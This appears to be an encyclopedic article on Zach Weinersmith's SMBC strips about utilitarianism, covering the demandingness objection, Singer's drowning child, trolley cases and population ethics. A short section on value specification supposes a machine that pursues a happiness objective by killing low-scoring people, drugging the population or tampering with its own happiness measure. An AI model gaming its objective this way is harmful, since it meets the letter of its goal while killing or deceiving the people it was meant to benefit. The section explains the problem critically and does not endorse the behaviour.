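# Zach Weinersmith's SMBC comics on utilitarianism, utility monsters and machine ethics

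## The comic and the moral theory it jokes about

*Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* (SMBC) is a daily webcomic that the American cartoonist Zach Weinersmith (born 1982) has produced since 2002. Its subjects include physics, economics, religion, sex and parenting, and many of its strips concern moral philosophy. Typically a character accepts an ethical theory, often utilitarianism, and somebody works out its ridiculous or horrible implications. Philosophers and teachers have taken up some of these strips, as have readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and effective altruists, who try to use evidence to find out how to do the most good.

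### The strip and its author

Weinersmith started SMBC in January 2002, while he was in college, as a three-panel strip about college students. That September he dropped the cast and switched to single-panel gags. Since then the comic's length has varied from day to day, from one panel to ten or more, with few recurring characters and hardly any continuing story.

Most strips come with hovertext, which appears when the reader's cursor rests on the drawing, and a bonus panel, or "votey", which opens from a button below the strip. A strip can therefore have three punch lines, and a reader who has seen only a copied image may have missed two of them. Because the dialogue is part of the drawing, anyone searching for a line depends on fan transcripts, some of which are generated by software and contain errors.

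The comic has a set of stock figures rather than a cast. SF Encyclopedia's *Weinersmith, Zach* lists threatening computers and robots, invading aliens, gods, demons and superheroes, and notes how often people get unwelcome news about their place in the universe from a conversation with an AI, an alien or God. Precocious children also appear often. These figures suit moral philosophy well because a robot can follow a rule to the letter without embarrassment, a superhero has none of the physical limits that excuse everyone else from heroic duties, and a child will keep asking questions when an adult would change the subject.

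Many recent SMBC comics are about machines. In 2026 Weinersmith filed *Philosophy*, *Experience*, *Paradox* and *Future* under the tag "AI", the last of them on 21 October.

Weinersmith has no training as a philosopher. He earned an English degree, worked in film for about two years, and later returned to university to study physics, partly to find material for the comic. Symmetry's *Jokes for nerds* credits him with "almost half of a physics degree" and says the knowledge in the strips comes from wide reading. In the article, he describes himself as a slow learner who works twice as hard.

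His nonfiction gives some idea of how he treats an argument. He and his wife, the biologist Kelly Weinersmith, began a book about settling space when they thought settlement might be coming soon. In a May 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, he said that the research took four or five years and that about two years in, they had found enough contrary evidence to reverse their thesis. They cut roughly 30% of the text and published *A City on Mars* (2023) as a sceptical book. Their test for keeping a fact was whether learning it would change somebody's proposal for a settlement.

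He also founded BAHFest (Bad Ad Hoc Hypotheses), a festival whose speakers defend absurd scientific theories before a panel of judges. According to Massimo Pigliucci's *“SMBC” Webcomic* (2014), which announced a podcast episode with Weinersmith as guest, the festival's target was evolutionary psychology. The utilitarian strips are similar in that each step of the reasoning looks respectable, but the audience can see that it has gone wrong.

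### Three claims inside utilitarianism

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally and try to maximize the total. They call the quantity they add up utility, which usually means happiness or well-being.

Utilitarianism contains at least three separate claims, though people tend to accept or reject them together. Different strips joke about different claims.

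1. **Only outcomes count.** A promise, a good intention, or the difference between killing someone and letting them die matters only through its effects.
2. **Everyone's utility can go into one sum.** A loss to one person is made good by a large enough gain to somebody else. This assumes a common unit in which to compare the two.
3. **The best total is a duty without limit.** If an available act would produce more utility than the one a person chose, the person chose wrongly, however much good the chosen act did.

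A person can hold some of these claims without the others. Someone who thinks that only outcomes count may still refuse to add up different people's well-being, and may rank outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. Someone who accepts both that only outcomes count and that well-being can be added up may say that an act is permissible once it does enough good. So a case that makes the third claim look absurd doesn't refute the other two, and a reader who concludes from a single strip that utilitarianism is wrong has usually concluded too much.

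The strip about Superman's duty to do the most good challenges utilitarianism's lack of a limit on how much good people must do. It dramatises the demandingness objection, which is that a moral theory requires more of people than morality can. The strip about a man named Felix challenges the practice of adding up everyone's utility. It draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imaginary being that gains more utility from any resource than others lose by giving it up.

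### Total and average

"The most utility" is itself ambiguous. Suppose a population has $n$ people and person $i$ has utility $u_i$. The total view tells us to maximise the sum:

$$U_{\text{total}} = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n$$

The average view tells us to maximise that sum divided by the number of people:

$$U_{\text{average}} = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n}{n}$$

The two views rank outcomes identically when the population stays the same, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change their order. They can rank outcomes differently when a choice affects how many people there are.

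On a scale where zero marks a life no better for the person living it than no life at all, an imaginary world A has ten people at 8 each, for a total of 80 and an average of 8. World B has the same ten people, still at 8, and ten more at 3, for a total of 110 and an average of 5.5. B is better on the total view, but A is better on the average view, even though nobody in B is worse off than in A and the ten extra people have lives worth living.

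Both verdicts have implications that few people find easy to accept. If a bigger sum is always better, then a world of a thousand people at 0.2 each, with a total of 200, is better than both earlier worlds, even though every life in it is barely worth having. On the average view, World B would improve if the ten people at 3 painlessly disappeared, provided the others didn't miss them. The average view is also open to the worry about adding people together, since it adds first and then divides.

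### Giving the aim to a machine

A human utilitarian who reaches a monstrous conclusion will normally stop and look for the mistake. Value specification is the problem of stating an aim for a machine that gives people what they want when the machine pursues it. It is hard largely because a machine need not stop as the human would. A machine built to pursue an aim also follows the implications of that aim that its designers never thought of.

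Suppose the designers of a powerful machine want people to be happier, and tell it to "maximise average happiness". In World B the machine can raise the average by improving lives, which is slow and expensive, or by removing the ten people at 3, which lifts the average from 5.5 to 8 at once. The instruction doesn't rule out removing them, because the designers left out what a human assistant would not have needed to be told. Changing the instruction to "maximise total happiness" protects those ten people only until the machine finds a way to replace everybody with a large enough population at 0.2.

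Each repair deals with the failure that somebody noticed. Adding "and don't kill anyone" leaves open whether the machine may prevent births, drug the population, or alter the instrument it uses to measure happiness. Developers of current AI systems rarely write down a single formula like this. They train models on examples, human ratings and written principles, so the specification is indirect, and the question becomes whether the ratings and principles capture what people meant. The comic version, with a robot and a one-line order, is much simpler, but it isolates the part of the difficulty that comes from the order itself.

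### How a strip can be a thought experiment

A philosopher who uses a thought experiment against a moral theory usually describes a case, works out what the theory implies about it, and invites the reader to judge that the implication is wrong. A reader who agrees has to give up the theory, the judgement, or the belief that the theory has this implication.

A strip can do all of this in a few panels. The drawing shows the case, the dialogue gives the derivation, and the reader's laugh or wince serves as the judgement. Weinersmith aims for that response. He said in the podcast interview *Episode 41* (2019) that in a good comic the reader has "an honest, visceral reaction" to the concept.

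A visceral reaction may not be good evidence about ethics. In AiPT!'s *Science Cartoonist Series* (2015), Weinersmith named skepticism as the movement he feels closest to and said he enjoys asking himself, "How do I know that this thing I feel is true is true?" A utilitarian can ask the same question of anyone who laughs at one of the strips. Our moral reactions come from ordinary life among small numbers of people, and they may be poor guides to cases involving superheroes or enormous populations. A critic can reply that every moral theory rests at some point on such reactions, including the reaction that suffering is bad, so a utilitarian can't discard them all.

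Nozick also proposed the experience machine, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life. If happiness is all that matters, it seems everyone should plug in, but many people don't want to. The hovertext of SMBC's *Experience*, from August 2026, mentions the machine without explaining this argument: "Somehow it become Experience Machine month?"

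Nozick set conditions that rule out reasons for refusing the machine that have nothing to do with the value of happiness. The machine works, and people inside it don't know they are inside, so that knowledge can't spoil the pleasure. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after them. He also told readers to ignore who would service the equipment. Without these conditions, a person might refuse because they expect the machine to break.

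A cartoonist has no room to spell out the conditions of a thought experiment, and trying would kill the joke. A reader who wants to use a strip as an argument has to add that the characters know the consequences for certain, that no better option exists, and that there are no side effects. The reader also has to decide which version of utilitarianism is under attack, total or average, with or without a limit on duty. Quite often the absurdity then shrinks, because the character has overlooked a consequence that a competent utilitarian would have counted, but if it remains, the theory has a real problem.

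Finally, the comics don't have an author who stands behind their conclusions. Nozick offered his cases as reasons against a view he rejected. A theory voiced in a comic is the character's, and even the hovertext, which often uses the word "I", is part of the fiction. The hovertext for *Paradox*, in which Weinersmith says he has been "siding with machines since well before they were about to annihilate us", should not be read as a statement of his views on AI.

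### What Weinersmith has said for himself

Weinersmith has made no documented statement for or against utilitarianism. In a 2009 interview he called his personal philosophy "pragmatic", which reveals little about his view of the theory. On the 2014 podcast episode, according to Pigliucci's announcement, Weinersmith raised a question about the ethics of offensive jokes, a topic closer to his work as a cartoonist than to the theory of value.

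The interview with 80,000 Hours is the fullest source, though most of it concerns space. In it, Weinersmith often argues from consequences. Asked whether settling Mars would protect humanity from extinction, he imagined someone dividing up money to get the species through the next century, and put the share for space settlement at "probably zero". But he also gave weight to considerations that don't look like quantities to be added up. He doubted that it could be ethical to have children on the Moon as a trial run for Mars, at least without a pressing reason, and he asked when outsiders have a right to veto somebody's private choice to leave Earth. Utilitarians and most of their opponents could accommodate both points, and the interview doesn't show which side he would take.

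Weinersmith said he had no ability to predict what language models would look like in five years. He saw a risk that governments might wait to regulate AI until "a robot start[s] killing people", and also a risk that they might write rules before they understand what needs regulating. As an artist, he found it a little creepy to watch AI approach his own career, but he hoped it would raise productivity and leave everyone more leisure, which for him would mean more time in the rose garden.

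Weinersmith came closer to the subject of the strips while arguing that physical resources don't limit human well-being. He said that if everybody's brain were in virtual reality "you can cram infinite value into their lives", and added that this seemed "kind of sad". Nozick relied on roughly that reaction, though Weinersmith was making a point about economics and didn't develop the idea.

The other remark came when the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked about sending digital minds into space. Weinersmith thought they might be the way to reach other stars, but said he didn't know where effective altruism stood on spreading nonhuman minds through the universe. Then he asked, "Are more minds better? I don't know." This question divides the total view from the average view. Rodriguez suggested that more happy minds "may be more better". Weinersmith repeated the phrase, but that doesn't amount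 to endorsing the total view.

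## Superman and the duty to do the most good

In the SMBC strip of 13 July 2011, Superman is told that he would help more people by turning a turbine than by fighting crime. When he hesitates, he is told that "every second of quibbling is another dead baby." He gives in and takes the job. His labour makes the world prosperous, but he has to give up everything he wanted to do with his own life, and he ends up worn out and unthanked.

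Nobody could have forced Superman to turn the turbine. He does it because he wants to do good and can't find a mistake in the argument, which makes the strip an unusually clear example of the demandingness objection. Many objections to utilitarianism describe a horrible outcome that the theory recommends, but here the outcome is very good for nearly everybody. The objection is that Superman can't have owed them such a large sacrifice.

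Dawson College's *Recognizing Utilitarian Strengths and Weaknesses*, a classroom exercise from Montreal, has students find two panels that show a strength of the theory and two that show a weakness, and then write out an argument from the strip with its premises and conclusion. (The exercise gives only a strip number, 2305, which appears to be the Superman strip's place in the archive.) One answer would be:

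1. Superman ought always to do whatever helps people most.
2. Turning the turbine helps people more than anything else he could do, including fighting crime and resting.
3. So he ought to turn the turbine.

The second premise is a factual claim and may well be false. The first is the moral premise, and it applies regardless of what Superman has already done. Even after a million hours at the turbine, he isn't entitled to an hour off, because his next hour will also do more good there than anywhere else.

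### How far he may favour himself

One way to give Superman his evenings back is to let him count his own interests for more than a stranger's. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed a permission of this kind in 1982 and called it an agent-centred prerogative. To see how much it helps, take an invented case. An hour's rest gives Superman a benefit $b_S$, and an hour at the turbine gives $n$ people a benefit of $b$ each. If he may count his own benefit $w$ times over, he may rest only when

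$$w \times b_S \ge n \times b$$

With equal benefits and $w = 1{,}000$, he may rest if the turbine would help 1,000 people, but not if it would help 1,001.

A weight of a thousand would let an ordinary person keep a benefit rather than give an equal one to each of a thousand strangers, and few people who find utilitarianism too demanding want to go that far. Even that weight would not let Superman leave the turbine. Suppose an hour of his work reaches two million people and gives each of them a hundredth of the benefit he would get from resting. The right-hand side is then 20,000 times $b_S$. A weight large enough to let him rest would also let everybody else ignore almost any disaster. Someone who thinks he may rest probably needs a different sort of limit, such as a cap on how much one person is morally required to give up over a lifetime.

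### The pill

A week after the strip appeared, the philosopher Regina Rini discussed it in *Enhanced Consequentialism* (2011), a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics. She asked why anyone should care that a theory makes outrageous demands of comic-book characters, and answered that technology may soon put the rest of us in Superman's position.

She starts with the excuse most people can give for taking an evening off, which is that their choices make little difference to the world. This excuse gets weaker as a person's power to do good increases, and Superman can't use it at all.

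Rini then takes up an old taunt against consequentialist philosophers, that if they care so much about results, they should quit philosophy, start a hedge fund and give the profits to good charities. She thinks the taunt fails as it stands, because a talent for philosophy isn't a talent for finance, and a philosopher can reasonably expect to do more good by staying in philosophy. But this defence depends on the philosopher's abilities, so Rini imagines a pill that sharpens a person's feel for numbers and probabilities so much that they would probably succeed in running a fund. Taking the pill has much better consequences than not taking it, so the consequentialist has to take it and then "leave philosophy for the City", London's financial district.

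The strip doesn't go this far, because Superman already has his powers and only has to decide how to use them, whereas Rini's philosopher has a duty to acquire them. The same reasoning applies to any other enhancement. Somebody who could become far stronger and hardier would have to do so, and might then have to spend her life unloading aid pallets in disaster areas, away from her family and with no time to paint. Even without a pill, a student choosing between a degree she would love and one that would make her more useful faces the same demand on a smaller scale.

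Rini conceded that the problem might eventually go away, because widespread enhancement could lift the poor out of poverty and leave less for anyone to do. Until then, only fairly well-off people could afford the treatment, and the whole burden would fall on them. She also told a commenter that she only wanted to raise some worries about what consequentialism entails, not to refute it.

### What her readers said

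A commenter called Matt objected that very high demands put people off doing anything, so a utilitarian would get better results by asking for less. He compared such demands to a rule that everyone must give away whatever they earn above £20,000, under which nobody would bother to earn more. Rini replied that ordinary people have no reason to lose heart over duties that fall only on the enhanced, just as we don't feel guilty about being unable to fly. Even if some did lose heart, the good done by the enhanced could easily make up for it. Rini added that a theorist who asks the public for little, while believing that people owe much more, still holds the demanding view but hides it. Rini traced this two-level "esoteric morality" to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick.

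Matt makes a good point about what a charity should put in its leaflets, but it doesn't help Superman, who has heard the full demand and hasn't been put off.

Michelle Hutchinson suggested that Superman should become a scalar consequentialist. On the scalar view, acts are better or worse than one another but aren't divided into right and wrong. Superman could then agree that turning the turbine is the best thing he can do without concluding that he does wrong when he stops. Rini asked what, within consequentialism, could justify choosing a good act over a vastly better one.

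A scalar consequentialist doesn't have to say whether Superman would be wrong to leave the turbine, because the scalar view only ranks acts as better or worse. But every reason that counts under the theory still favours the turbine. Another commenter, Peter, took roughly this position about himself. He said it might be "better" if he lived as Superman does, but he wouldn't do so unless something stronger than utilitarian arithmetic forced him to. The scalar view also has a drawback in other cases. Without a line between right and wrong, a consequentialist can't say that a murderer acted wrongly, only that other acts would have been much better.

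Patrick Brinich-Langlois, who called himself a biased utilitarian, objected that the pill wouldn't work as Rini described. Existing fund managers would take it too, and no sensible investor would leave money with a brilliant manager when extremely brilliant ones were available. Rini answered that the objection applies only to competitive jobs, not to work like unloading pallets.

He also argued that most people in rich countries "already have superpowers of a sort". He estimated that someone on an average income in the United States or Britain could save a couple of dozen lives a year. Utilitarianism therefore already requires such people to do all the good they can, and an enhancement that multiplied their power would make little difference to how they should spend their free time. Rini largely accepted this. She wrote that the worries existed before enhancement, which makes them worse by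 removing the excuse that one person can't do much. Brinich-Langlois, however, thought the strip was an equally strong objection to undemanding systems of ethics, since he couldn't see how one person's free time could matter more than millions of lives.

The discussion then turned to what could justify a limit on duty. A commenter named Dave complained that ethical theories tell people which direction to go in but not how far. Rini recommended Susan Wolf's paper "Moral Saints" (1982), in which Wolf argues that the standard theories demand so much moral goodness that it crowds out the other things that give a life value. Peter replied that if losing those things makes people less happy, a utilitarian already has a reason to protect them, and if it doesn't, he couldn't see why the loss mattered. Dave answered that reading Nabokov and helping the world's poorest people compete for the same hours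 but have different kinds of value. They disagree about the second of the three claims inside utilitarianism, that everything valuable can go into one sum, and someone who accepts it will find it hard to justify spending those hours on Nabokov.

### The child in the pond

If Brinich-Langlois is right, Superman's predicament is ordinary. Peter Singer argued as much in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer asks readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a small child is drowning. (Another SMBC strip puts a utilitarian child in a lake.) Wading in is easy and safe, but it will muddy your clothes. In the version retold in Neri's *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, a review of a 2025 book about the argument, it will ruin your new shoes. Almost everyone agrees that you must go in.

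Singer explains this judgement with the principle that if we can prevent something bad without "sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. Deaths from poverty are bad, and people in rich countries can prevent some of them by giving up things that matter far less than a life, so they ought to give. He thinks it makes no difference that the dying child is far away or that many other people could also help.

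The principle is weaker than utilitarianism because it requires people only to prevent bad things, not to produce as much good as possible. Someone who refuses to add up different people's well-being could accept it. It is still extremely demanding, because neither new shoes nor a holiday is comparable in importance to a child's life, and the principle applies again after every donation.

In *Sometimes There Is Nothing Wrong with Letting a Child Drown* (2015), Timmerman objects that people judge the pond case as if it were a rare emergency. He argues that someone who met drowning children every day of her life would do nothing wrong if, at some point, she let one drown to keep something for herself.

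Readers of LessWrong had argued about the same thing two years earlier, under JonahS's *Some reservations about Singer's child-in-the-pond argument* (2013). JonahS was a former analyst at GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. His reservation was that saving a life through a charity costs much more than a pair of shoes. He preferred a case adapted from the philosopher Peter Unger, in which you can save a child from a train only by diverting it into your parked car, which is worth what a good malaria charity spends to save a life. JonahS expected most people to say that diverting the train is right, but not that the obligation is as strong as the one to save the child in the pond.

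In 2013, one commenter gave the sum at stake as $2,000. More recent estimates for the best charities are roughly $3,000 to $5,000 per life saved. At $5,000 each, saving the two dozen lives a year that Brinich-Langlois had in mind would cost $120,000, which is more than most Americans or Britons earn.

Singer's conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. A post on GiveWell's blog bases the challenge on global inequality instead, arguing that the money someone spends on luxuries could do far more for somebody else, whether or not it could have saved a life. A higher price does weaken the comparison with the pond. A commenter on *The drowning child argument is simply correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that most people feel obliged to make major sacrifices for strangers, and pointed out that hardly anyone gives a stranger a kidney. But that is evidence about how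 people behave, and Singer claims that they ought to behave differently.

The LessWrong commenter kalium thought the important difference was whether the duty has an end, rather than how much it costs. If the passer-by is wearing a good suit as well as expensive shoes, a rescue at the pond costs about as much as saving a life by donating. After one rescue you can go home and feel good about yourself, but kalium wrote that after accepting an obligation to people one has never met, "there is nowhere I can stop and still feel decent". Kalium found it easier to give nothing than to save ten lives and then decide that an eleventh would cost too much.

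Said Achmiz imagined passing the pond and finding a child in it every day. He wrote that he would eventually get angry and ask why nobody had put up a fence. Another commenter, gjm, agreed that a fence would be better but saw no equivalent for malaria, where bed nets looked like the best option and telling the authorities that people were dying would achieve little.

Pablo suggested living with the duty by setting a budget in advance, with a modest amount to spend freely. JonahS noted that each further donation is a bigger sacrifice, because a pair of shoes matters more to someone who can't replace it, so the duty fits common sense less and less as giving goes on. Kalium accepted that the duty would eventually end, when the giver was as badly off as the people receiving help, but did not intend to go that far.

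Richard_Kennaway thought Singer's argument was well made, but he rejected its conclusion and therefore the obligation that led to it. He refused to make himself "a slave to an ethical system", and cited two examples as warnings, the Superman of the strip and George Price, a population geneticist who gave away his possessions to help homeless people in London and killed himself in 1975.

Kennaway's critics, including gjm and Viliam_Bur, didn't find the second warning frightening. They thought it was a good trade for one man to have a miserable life so that an enormous number of people could have good ones. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since Kennaway could agree that the world is better at the end of the strip than at the beginning and still deny that Superman had a duty to make it so. To show that he had that duty, gjm's side also needs utilitarianism's third claim,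 that we are always obliged to bring about the best total.

### Other jobs for Superman

Comics readers have used the strip to defend Superman's usual behavior. Ipsifendus's *That's WHY He's Superman* (2024), a post on the community site MetaFilter, shared a video about why Superman bothers to rescue cats. One reader complained that he spends time on small dramatic gestures while larger problems go unsolved. Another replied that Superman isn't "Utilitarian Maximizer Man", and that if he were, "you'd just end up with that SMBC strip".

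Some of the defences in the thread were utilitarian. A commenter called straight argued that the world is better off with a Superman who stays a good person than with one who drives himself insane trying to be a robot or a god. If that is true, a careful utilitarian would tell him to save the cat. The argument would not apply to a Superman who could work at the turbine indefinitely without going mad, so it justifies rest only for people with fairly ordinary minds.

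Effective altruists have been more interested in whether the turbine is Superman's best option. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who has taught a course on the psychology of effective altruism, asks his students what they would do with Superman's powers for 24 hours if they wanted to do the most good. Many begin by proposing to kill or jail some foreign leader, until classmates point out that assassinations create martyrs. Others want Superman to rescue people in distress, as he does in the comics, which leads the class to ask why he should save a few people at a time when he could dig canals or deliver medicine. The students also have to work out how he would know which plan was best, since he is not omniscient. When Miller described these classes on the EA Forum, a commenter linked to the SMBC strip as having a similar premise.

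Another reader recommended *A Common Sense Guide to Doing the Most Good*, an unfinished story by Alexander Wales. Brainwane's MetaFilter post *I want my life to flash before your eyes* (2022) describes it as addressing "the Crank Problem". Wales's Superman auctions his time in five-minute blocks instead of turning a crank, and gives the proceeds to charity. A day has 288 blocks, ten of which go to administration, and the others rarely sell for less than a million dollars, so he earns over $100 billion in his first full year. At $5,000 a life, that would save about twenty million people if the opportunities to save lives at that price didn't run out first.

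He can do this only because he has a staff of two hundred, including ethicists, scientists and analysts who estimate the effects of each contract. On MetaFilter, the user straight thought these people were at least as fantastical as Superman, since their superpower is predicting consequences reliably. With their help he has found a much better job than the turbine, but it hasn't given him any more time to himself. He has stopped sleeping, because he doesn't need to, and he no longer talks to people.

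## Trolleys, a drowning utilitarian and a trillion people

Some SMBC strips are about philosophers' thought experiments, and the characters tend to complain that the situation could never arise or wouldn't last. Sometimes the strips mock utilitarianism's critics. The hovertext of *Hun* (2026) describes the strip as "making fun of naive objections to consequentialism, but I am not 100% certain."

### The driver and the surgeon

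The trolley problem goes back to a case that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. A runaway tram is about to kill five people, and the driver can steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think he should. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the problem and developed a companion case, in which a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants and a healthy patient whose organs would save them all. Almost nobody thinks the surgeon may kill the healthy patient. Yet in both cases one person dies instead of five, so a theory that judges acts only by their outcomes seems to approve of both killings. According to the commentary on another philosophy webcomic, Existential Comics' *The Last Chance at Happiness, with Jeremy Bentham*, the theory might even require the surgeon to kill him.

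SMBC answers the puzzle in strip no. 6427, from 16 June 2022. According to the machine-made transcript on SMBC Wiki's *Solved* page, a character says that the trolley problem is easy, because you kill the smaller number of people, and that the surgeon obviously shouldn't kill anyone. The questioner calls this hypocrisy because the cases have the same structure. The character replies that it is "ecology", not hypocrisy, because the driver has had extremely bad luck and will probably never be in a runaway trolley again, while a surgeon who kills whenever it would save more lives will keep killing. The character adds that people will then be too afraid to go near surgeons, and that soon nothing will function, because people can be killed whenever "some morality equation turns up".

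The cases also differ because the driver will kill somebody whatever he does, whereas the surgeon can either kill one person or let five die. Neither character mentions this. Econlib's *flaws in the greatest good for the greatest number* reports Michael Munger's argument that Adam Smith had already found the relevant principle in 1759: intentionally killing an innocent person is clearly immoral, but letting him die from independent causes may not be. The principle doesn't cover one of Thomson's versions of the problem, in which a bystander can throw a switch to divert the trolley. Most people think he may do this, although he could let the five die.

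Another proposal is that it matters whether the killer intends the death. The surgeon's plan fails if his patient gets away, whereas the driver would be glad if the man on the side track jumped clear. Prospect's *Matters of life and death* describes military cadets discussing a variant in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a fat man into its path. None of them would do it. They compared diverting the trolley to bombing a military installation in the knowledge that civilians will die, and pushing the man to killing civilians deliberately.

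The character in "Solved" uses neither distinction. All his objections to the surgeon are about consequences, so a utilitarian can accept them.

### A surgeon nobody will catch

The character sounds like a rule utilitarian, someone who holds that an act is right if it is allowed by the rules whose general acceptance would do the most good. Mohler, in *Utilitarian Strategies*, credits this approach to John Stuart Mill and says Mill told us to find general rules likely to maximise happiness and follow them. Scholars disagree about how far Mill held this view. But the character could equally be an act utilitarian, who judges each act by its results and has noticed that killing patients frightens other patients.

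Secrecy separates the two readings. Suppose the healthy patient has no family, the records will show a bad reaction to the anaesthetic, and the surgeon will never do it again. An act utilitarian has to weigh four extra lives against the risk of exposure. If the killing has a probability $p$ of coming out, and exposure would scare enough people away from hospitals to cost $L$ lives, then killing the patient is the better act when

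$$4 > p \times L$$

If exposure would cost 1,000 lives, the surgeon should go ahead when the risk of exposure, $p$, is below 0.4%. When philosophers stipulate that nobody will ever find out, $p$ is zero, and an act utilitarian can no longer use the character's reason for sparing the patient.

Act utilitarians usually reply that no real surgeon could be so sure, and that a surgeon who thinks he can be is more dangerous than one who never makes the calculation. That is a good reason to train surgeons never to make it, but it doesn't change what the theory implies about a surgeon who happens to be right.

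The rule utilitarian has a better answer. If society accepted a rule that surgeons may kill when they are certain of getting away with it, people would know about the rule even if they never heard of a killing, and anyone who went to hospital alone would have reason to be afraid. So the best rules forbid secret killings too. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought it was "rule worship" to obey a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good, and it's hard to see how someone who values rules only for their results can answer him. The rule utilitarian also seems to give the wrong reason for forbidding the killing. Frightening the other patients is bad, but most of us think the killing is wrong mainly because of what it does to the man on the operating table.

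Even the claim that society would collapse depends on how the killings are organised. In 1975 the British philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery in which a computer picks a healthy person to die whenever their organs could save two or more others. If the lottery worked, everyone would have a better chance of reaching old age. The character could reply that officials would cheat, or that people would hate living under it, and he might well be right. But his objection to killing patients would then rest on a guess about how the lottery would work in practice.

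### Loathing people in secret

The child in SMBC's *Utilitarian Judgment*, published on 10 September 2015, also relies on secrecy, though nobody dies. The biologist Jerry Coyne posted the strip on his site, Why Evolution Is True, after his colleague Matthew Cobb sent it to him in an email headed "Ouch!" Coyne's readers quoted the child as saying "When you judge other people in your mind, you feel better". As they understood the rest, looking down on people is pleasant and doesn't harm them as long as it never shows, so a good utilitarian should cultivate a deep-seated loathing of others and hide it.

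Coyne objected that voicing moral views can improve society. He wrote that civil rights, women's rights and gay rights did not become the norm through "silent judgement". The child could accept this and speak up whenever it would help, but still loathe people the rest of the time.

Several readers doubted that loathing feels good. One imagined despising everyone at the fencing club and then going home to despise their parents, and expected to feel alienated in both places. Another said people would have to be amazing actors whose opinions never affect their behavior. These replies resemble the objection that the surgeon couldn't keep his secret. They may well be true of real people, but anyone testing the theory can stipulate that the loathing is delightful and perfectly hidden.

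One reader distinguished welfare from feeling good and raised an objection that still holds. If utility means being better off, enjoying a false sense of superiority over people who are pretty much your equals adds no utility. A utilitarian who measures utility by pleasure can't make this objection and has to count the loathing as a gain. Other commenters thought everybody was being too academic about a joke at the expense of the British. One pointed out that the philosopher is a kid who has just heard of utilitarianism and thinks he has found something the philosophers missed.

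### The suit and the lake

No. 7290, which probably appeared around autumn 2024, judging from its number, begins with Peter Singer's drowning child. In the transcript on SMBC Wiki, a man in a suit sees a child up to the neck in a lake and announces that a life is more important than his clothing. The child, also a utilitarian, protests that the coat is worth several hundred dollars, which could save the lives of the poorest children in other countries. Both stop to think, and a trolley runs them over. "It's okay! I saved three people!" the driver calls, and in the bonus panel he suggests donating their organs. According to the hovertext, he then drowns, making it "a moral stalemate", with three people dead and three saved.

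The child has the arithmetic wrong. At $3,000 to $5,000 per life saved, a $500 coat pays for between a tenth and a sixth of a life, and less if it sells second-hand. So the man should wade in, though he could save the coat too by taking it off first. If the suit would sell for $20,000, the child would have a point, because the money could save at least four lives. A utilitarian would then need another reason to rescue the child in the lake.

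The two consider whether such dilemmas capture "local social bonds, market structures, and the limited science of developmental economics". Each of these could supply a further reason. In a town where passers-by pull children out of lakes, parents can let their children play near the water. They would lose that security if rescuers first stopped to work out what their clothes were worth. The coat is worth several hundred dollars only while other people want to buy it, and if every utilitarian sold a coat, the price would fall. No one knows exactly what the money would do abroad, either. The Nobel-winning economist Amartya Sen found that twentieth-century famines often had causes other than a lack of food. Where farmers have lost the right to decide what to grow or where to sell it, a donation may not restore that right.

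A philosopher can try to remove these features one at a time. In Astral Codex Ten's *More Drowning Children*, Scott Alexander describes somebody who doesn't recognise a child drowning in the local river and concludes that it can't be any fellow citizen's child. Anyone who would still jump in has a reason that doesn't depend on knowing the family.

Some anthropologists share the man and the child's worry, and complain that trolley problems and similar dilemmas are too "thin". *Off the Rails* (Heywood and Reed, 2023) discusses this complaint and suggests how philosophers might defend the dilemmas. In an interview with Then Do Better, David Edmonds, who wrote the book about Singer's pond, discussed whether thought experiments are useful at all, which the economist Diane Coyle doubts.

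The questioner in "Solved" gives the usual defence, that the case is "meant to be an abstraction". The character answers that the universe then contains only seven beings, created to test how they would handle a moral dilemma, and that anyone living there should spite the evil deity responsible by killing everybody they can. The joke treats whatever the description leaves out as if it didn't exist. A philosopher who mentions only seven people means that the rest of the world is there as usual and gives no reason to prefer either track. Small details can change the answer. Philosophy Now's *How To Get Off Our Trolleys* supposes that the person alone on the track is a world-famous surgeon who will go on to save many lives, in which case a utilitarian may have to spare the surgeon and kill the group.

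How much it matters that a thought experiment leaves out institutions depends on what it is used for. If someone claims that we should always minimise deaths, a single clear exception refutes the claim, however strange the circumstances. Singer wants to tell people what to do with their money, so he has to show that giving to a distant charity resembles wading into a pond in the ways that matter, and markets and governments affect whether it does. The 2023 post *reflections on repugnant conclusion*, on the blog Further or Alternatively, argues that it isn't silly to think real choices resemble thought experiments in relevant respects. The cadets' example of bombing a military target near civilians probably resembles one as closely as any real choice does.

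### A trillion slightly happy people

In the strip transcribed on SMBC Wiki's *Trolley* page, the trolley can predict the future. It can either kill 500 people past reproductive age or run over one man's testicles, which would prevent 501 of his descendants from ever existing. According to the caption, studying population ethics, which compares outcomes with different people in them, has destroyed the narrator's belief in consistent moral frameworks.

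The gap is wider in years of life than in number of lives, which is 501 to 500. If the people in the crowd have 25 good years left each, killing them takes away 12,500 years of life. The descendants, at 80 years each, would have 40,080. On the total view, the trolley should therefore hit the crowd. Edmonds gave some weight to the same consideration when an interviewer asked whether he would kill five people today or five in a hundred years. He narrowly chose the later killings, because killing people now might also prevent others from being born.

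Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) where this reasoning leads. However many people have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, "if other things are equal", even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion. If $n$ people have utility $u$ each, and a life barely worth living has a small positive utility $e$, the larger population has the greater total once its size $N$ satisfies

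$$N > \frac{n \times u}{e}$$

Ten billion people at 100 each have a total of a trillion. At 0.01 each, any population above a hundred trillion beats them.

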